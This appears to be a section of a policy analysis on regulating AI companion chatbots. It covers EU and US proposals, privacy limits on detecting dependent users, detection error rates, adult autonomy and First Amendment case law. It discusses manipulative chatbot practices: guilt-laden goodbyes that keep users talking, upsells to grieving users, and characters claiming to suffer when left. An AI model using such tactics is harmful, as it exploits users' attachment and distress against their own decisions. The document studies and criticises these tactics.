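The criticism of the vocabulary is fair. The trials of AI companions don't show clinical addiction either, and a law that required proof of it would fail. But consumer law has never required a diagnosis, only an effect on people's decisions, and the experiments on goodbyes found that a chatbot can keep people talking by dropping a hint as they try to leave. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can respond to signs that someone is about to stop by writing something new to keep them there. Rules that demand more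 of companies should also need stronger evidence. An off switch costs a company little, so moderate evidence is enough, while a ban on warm or affectionate chatbots would need far more evidence than anyone has.

The German government objected in mid-October, before the proposal came out. 东方财富网 reports that it wanted to amend the existing consumer directives rather than create a new law covering many fields, and that it saw insufficient evidence of a need to turn the Directive into a regulation. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, so if Germany's view prevailed, the Commission would lose its planned power to investigate and fine companies under the Act. The new definitions could be kept in an amended directive, but national authorities would remain in charge of applying them to companies such as Luka and Character Technologies, which are based in the United States and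 sell across the EU.

### Bills in Congress

US federal bills focus on children and on compensation after harm. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Adults would get regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. The House of Representatives has passed a KIDS Act, which has the same name as the European proposal and also focuses on children, but is otherwise different.

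The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would do more for adults. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress, which the FTC ordinarily doesn't count. A dependent user would still have to prove that the design caused the distress, using evidence that the company holds, but the user's lawyers could demand documents in the lawsuit.

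None of these bills would prohibit a company from making an adult feel guilty for leaving, or from selling to an adult who has just disclosed a death. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

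## Can dependent users be protected without surveillance or paternalism?

Dependent users can mostly be protected without surveillance or paternalism if the law bans exploitative tactics for every user instead of asking companies to work out who is dependent. A rule against pleading with users who try to cancel requires no information about them and doesn't restrict their relationship with the product. But such bans do little about attachment that grows out of ordinary warmth, and in the United States they may conflict with the First Amendment.

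### The privacy cost of finding vulnerable users

A company can't give a grieving user special treatment unless it knows about the grief. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), from a think tank that companies help fund, argues that a company with a duty to protect vulnerable people would have to keep checking who is vulnerable, because that changes with people's health, money and relationships. The company might collect or infer the finances, habits and psychological traits of all its users, most of whom need no protection. It would also have a reason to avoid privacy-enhancing technology, because it would make those checks harder.

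The objection is particularly serious for companion apps because the evidence would come from intimate conversations. A record that someone is probably depressed would be useful to an advertiser, a blackmailer or the app's next owner. The states feared that a buyer would get data including Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats some inferences about users as strictly as direct statements. It prohibits companies from processing health data and other sensitive categories unless an exception applies, such as the user's explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, where a partner's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation. The Court held that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly get the same protection. A label such as "probably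 depressed" is therefore very likely to be health data. "Lonely" or "recently widowed" probably isn't, though a score that combined such facts to estimate someone's mental health might be.

Even non-sensitive data need a legal basis. SAICC's *Companionship without privacy*, an analysis of several companion apps, explains that a company can rely on its contract with a user only for processing essential to the service. It argues that an app needs explicit consent even to store sensitive chats for checking its model. On that strict view, a company would need consent before monitoring chats for signs of depression, and some of the people most at risk would refuse. Legislators could authorise the monitoring, because the GDPR allows exceptions for a substantial public interest, but they would then be ordering the surveillance that CIPL fears.

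The strongest argument that protection need not mean more surveillance is that the app already processes the chats. It has to process "my husband died on Tuesday" to answer. It can respond gently, or give a crisis line's number to someone who mentions suicide, without creating a lasting record. Most of the added intrusion comes from storing a label about the user that carries over into later conversations and that the sales software can read. A law could require the immediate response and prohibit the stored label. The proposed Digital Fairness Act goes partway, since it would not require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable.

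This reply works for a crisis but less well for dependence, which develops over weeks or months. Markers of harm like those used in gambling require a history of the user's behaviour. Some of that history, such as deletions, spending and overnight use, can be collected without analysing what anyone wrote, but these markers also reveal the least about why someone is using the app.

### How accurate is detection?

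Software can detect signs of distress better than chance, but research on related problems gives little reason to trust it to tell dependent users from others. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues tested whether the language of patients' Facebook posts could predict a diagnosis of depression in their medical records. Given one patient with the diagnosis and one without, their model rated the diagnosed patient as more likely to have depression 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A 2019 review by Bradley Belsher and colleagues found that, for most models for predicting suicide, at most about 1% of the people flagged as high risk went on to die by suicide.

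Today's language models interpret conversation far better than the software in those studies, and recognising an explicit statement about suicide is much easier than predicting a death. Dependence is harder to recognise because there is no agreed diagnosis to test a detector against, and someone who chats affectionately every night may be dependent or content.

Even an accurate detector of dependence makes many mistakes when dependence is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The table shows the results per million users for a companion app where 5% of users are dependent and a general assistant where 0.15% are. The detector's accuracy and the companion app's 5% rate are assumptions. The 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is only a rough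 substitute for dependence.

| Per million users | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| Correctly flagged | 45,000 | 1,350 |
| Missed | 5,000 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 47,500 | 49,925 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 51% | 97% |

The harm from these errors depends on what the company does to the users it flags. If it stops showing them sales offers, a user flagged by mistake loses almost nothing. If it caps their conversations or closes their accounts, tens of thousands of people could lose a companion by mistake. A detector with this accuracy could therefore justify mild measures but not severe ones.

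Many mild measures don't need a detector. Safe defaults for everyone, such as plain goodbyes and no unprompted messages, would also protect people who hide their distress, whom a detector would miss. Users who like notifications from their character could turn them back on. Defaults can't identify suicidal users, however, so an app would still need to respond when someone explicitly says they are suicidal.

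### Adults who want the relationship

Many adults know what a companion app is and still want one. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that companions can support people's autonomy by helping them connect with others, develop their personality and build an identity. They add that most documented interactions have been harmless, and that a companion without human-like qualities would not be much of a companion. On this view, a regulator who tries to prevent attachment through product design is deciding which relationships adults may have.

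Users' own accounts support part of this argument. Teo and colleagues cite a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3% said the chatbot had stopped them thinking about suicide. They also cite a study by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues of a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Members said they felt less lonely and always had support available. Many had become attached while using a chatbot for something else. Some also worried about dependence or grieved when an update changed their companion.

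These reports come from people who chose to use the products, with no comparison group, and users who had a bad experience may have left before anyone asked them. The reports therefore can't establish that companions prevent suicide. They are good evidence that some users value these relationships highly, and that is enough to support the autonomy argument.

Calling these users vulnerable could also hurt them. Someone who learns that software has classed her as vulnerable because she talks to a character every night may feel ashamed, and may stop confiding in it without finding anyone else to talk to. Others might hide their grief so the app doesn't restrict them. Reluctance to accept such a label may be one reason many vulnerable customers of British financial firms don't tell their provider about their needs. People also form strong attachments to pets, novels and dead relatives, and regulators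 don't usually treat the attachment itself as a problem.

The strongest reply is that a ban on exploitative tactics can protect users' choices. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, most people who kept talking after a manipulative reply to their goodbye repeated that they were leaving. A rule against such messages would help people leave when they had already decided to. The example app could drop all four of its practices and still offer affection, memory and romance. The law also wouldn't have to classify anyone as vulnerable, because it would apply to the company's conduct.

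Consent at sign-up doesn't settle the question, because users can't foresee how attached they will become. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for vulnerabilities that arise through continuing interaction and that nobody can fully specify in advance.

Some people want a jealous or needy character, much as others enjoy a sad film, and a ban on all jealous or needy dialogue would spoil a good deal of fiction. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the ban only when a user is trying to leave, cut back or cancel, or is deciding on a purchase, and by allowing such dialogue even then if the user has explicitly asked for it. Companies would try to turn this exception into a box that everyone ticks at sign-up, so users should have to make the request unprompted.

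Warmth is a harder problem because there is no separate tactic to ban. In the British trial, even moderate warmth made people more eager to seek AI companionship. Teo and colleagues suggest that more human-like design presumably brings both more benefit and more harm. If so, any rule that made companions colder would make them worse for contented users to protect others. The average harm in the trials is too small to justify that for adults. Companies could still offer a voluntary time limit and an easy way to reduce contact gradually, and publish evidence on how users fare over time.

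### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

In the United States, companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, argues that without this protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems may provide, and people could use lawsuits to make developers remove ideas they dislike. AEI, a think tank, has published a related argument based on a Supreme Court ruling that protected video games as speech. It argues that even if lawyers call a chatbot a defective product, the alleged harm still came from words. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that limits on output also restrict users' freedom to receive information.

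The Supreme Court strengthened this objection on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from offering minors "conversion therapy", and a counsellor who only talked to her clients challenged the law. Den Haese, in *The First Amendment in Therapy*, reports that the Court ruled 8–1 that the ban probably violates the First Amendment when applied to certain talk therapy. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a law that regulates such therapy by the counsellor's viewpoint must survive strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

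The industry group NetChoice concludes in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that a government can't avoid the First Amendment by calling speech "conduct". A companion app company could add that a rule allowing a character to recommend a break but not to ask the user to stay also favours one viewpoint. The company would also argue that if a state can't easily control what a therapist tells a distressed teenager, it can't easily control what a chatbot tells an adult either.

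The best answer separates the content of messages from the commercial design around them. Officials have to read messages to enforce a content rule, but not to enforce a design rule, such as a limit on the steps needed to cancel or a requirement that notifications be off by default. Commercial speech lies between the two. The First Amendment protects advertising less strongly than political or artistic speech and doesn't protect misleading advertising at all. A company's plea to a user not to cancel looks a lot like advertising, even if a character delivers it.

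Other replies are weaker. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots deserve much less protection than social media because they respond to individuals and are not a "modern public square", but a private conversation is speech too. Some scholars argue that a language model can't produce speech because it has no intention to communicate, but this argument doesn't address the user's right to receive its output.

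Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted in July 2026. The judge in the Garcia case declined, at an early stage, to hold that the output was speech, and the case then settled. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and the victim's widow was still contesting it in October, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

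### What courts have decided about addictive design

Rulings on social media laws are the best guide to how courts might treat design rules for AI companions. Their conclusions differ, and most are preliminary decisions about whether a state can enforce a law while a lawsuit continues.

California has had the most important success. Its law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These feeds select posts using information about the user. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that choosing posts is expression, citing Moody v. NetChoice (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as expressive but left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the feed rules in September 2025, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack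 on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). But it found that a rule against showing minors a post's "like" count was probably unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports.

The three companies then brought challenges based on how their own feeds work. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) reasoned that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Removing hate speech applies a human judgment about what is unacceptable, while recommending cat videos applies only a formula's estimate of what the user will watch. The companies answered that employees had chosen to make the software maximise engagement, but Davila held that the companies had not shown this goal to be itself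 an expressive message.

*A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the order harms platforms' speech rights and minors' ability to find lawful content. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) presents EFF's argument that the law infringes teenagers' own rights. Later in August, the judge again refused to suspend the law, and in September the companies urged an appeals court to block it, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

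Ohio also won a case over its law requiring parental consent before children under 16 can open social media accounts. On June 18, 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the law by two votes to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, 2026). A passage quoted in JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors* distinguishes between harm from "prolonged and unregulated exposure" and a state's judgement about subject matter. That distinction would suit a law about dependence, which also concerns prolonged exposure. But NetChoice has defeated similar laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia, according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*.

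Several other kinds of rule have failed, at least for now:

- **Health warnings.** In November 2025 a judge blocked a Colorado law that made platforms tell minors about the health effects of social media (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025)).
- **Bans on harmful features.** In December 2025 a judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs that platforms know can harm users, because it reached too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)).
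- **Time limits.** In February 2026 a judge blocked Virginia's daily limits on minors' use of social media (DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026)).

In September 2026 xAI failed to stop Minnesota from enforcing a ban on technology that "nudifies" images of people. The judge found that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that xAI's wait of almost three months before suing also counted against it. The decision therefore gives little guidance on whether the First Amendment protects AI output in general.

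### Which rules for companion apps would survive?

Davila's reasoning only partly helps regulators. By his logic, a company's decision to train a companion to prolong conversations is not expressive in itself. But a companion produces new sentences, while a feed arranges other people's posts, and a court may see those new sentences as the company's speech or as something users have a right to hear. The laws that won in court also protect children, often by giving parents a say, and parents can't consent on behalf of adult users.

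Rules about cancellation, default settings and notice of price changes are the safest, because they apply whatever a character says. They would cover much of practice (d), charging more for access to a familiar personality. A rule against practice (c), a character's claim to suffer when left alone, would be fairly safe if it covered only false claims used to sell or renew a subscription. In an ordinary chat, the company would have a good argument that the claim is fiction.

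Practice (a), the guilt-laden goodbye, is a harder case. When a user tries to cancel, the company is trying to keep a paying customer, so a court could treat the message as commercial speech. At an everyday goodbye, an official would have to read the message to identify guilt or neediness, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. Washington State's list of manipulative techniques has the same weakness, although a court may accept more regulation for minors than for adults.

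Restricting practice (b), offering a paid upgrade to a user in distress, raises a problem under an older case, Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011). The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of data about doctors' prescriptions to market drugs to them. Davila distinguished that case because the drug companies were using data to make a sales message more persuasive, whereas the feeds had no message. An offer timed to a user's grief is much closer to the drug companies' marketing. A state could answer that it was protecting confidences, and that a grieving customer is far easier to exploit than a doctor. A rule limiting every use of intimate chats beyond running the service would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than one aimed only at marketing.

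The Arkansas ruling shows the risk of copying the British duties of care in a single vague sentence. A duty to measure outcomes and keep records would probably be easier to defend than a ban on any feature that might cause harm. Plain notices that a chatbot is AI also look safer than warnings about mental health, because they state an undisputed fact. NetChoice's pending challenges to warning-label laws in California and New York may provide more guidance (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*; Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

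European lawmakers have more freedom. EU law protects expression too, but it allows proportionate restrictions, and courts generally accept more restrictions on advertising than on political speech.

### Three approaches compared

Lawmakers can require companies to detect dependent individuals, give extra protection to defined groups, or ban a tactic for everyone.

| | Detecting individuals | Protecting groups | Banning a tactic for all users |
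|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anyone the system recognises, whatever their age or status | Members of the group, such as minors | Every user, but only against the banned tactics |
| Intrusion | High, because it needs a history of behaviour or intimate chats | Moderate, because users may have to prove their age or status | Low, because the company needs to know nothing about the user |
| Main errors | Flags many contented users and misses people who hide their distress | Misses vulnerable people outside the group and restricts robust people inside it | Stops some messages that users would enjoy and misses newly invented tactics |
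| Ease of enforcement | Hard, because inspectors must assess the detector and what the company did with its results | Fairly easy once the company knows who belongs | Easiest, because inspectors can use test accounts |

For adults, a ban on specific tactics should come first. It protects the example app's user without diagnosing, labeling or profiling them, and an inspector can check compliance by opening an account and trying to leave. Its main weaknesses are that someone has to keep the list of banned tactics up to date and that American courts may reject the parts that depend on a message's wording.

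Group protection makes most sense for children, because age is easy to define and the law already treats children differently. It still burdens adults, who may have to prove their age. A register of lonely or bereaved people would be far worse than age checks.

Detection should have a narrow role. An app should respond when someone says they are suicidal, and it could treat deletions or spending as a reason to offer help that the user is free to ignore. This leaves some people with little protection, such as a user who has grown dependent on a kind, honest companion that never pleads or upsells. A ban on manipulative tactics would not help that user, and only detection could find them, though it would often be wrong.
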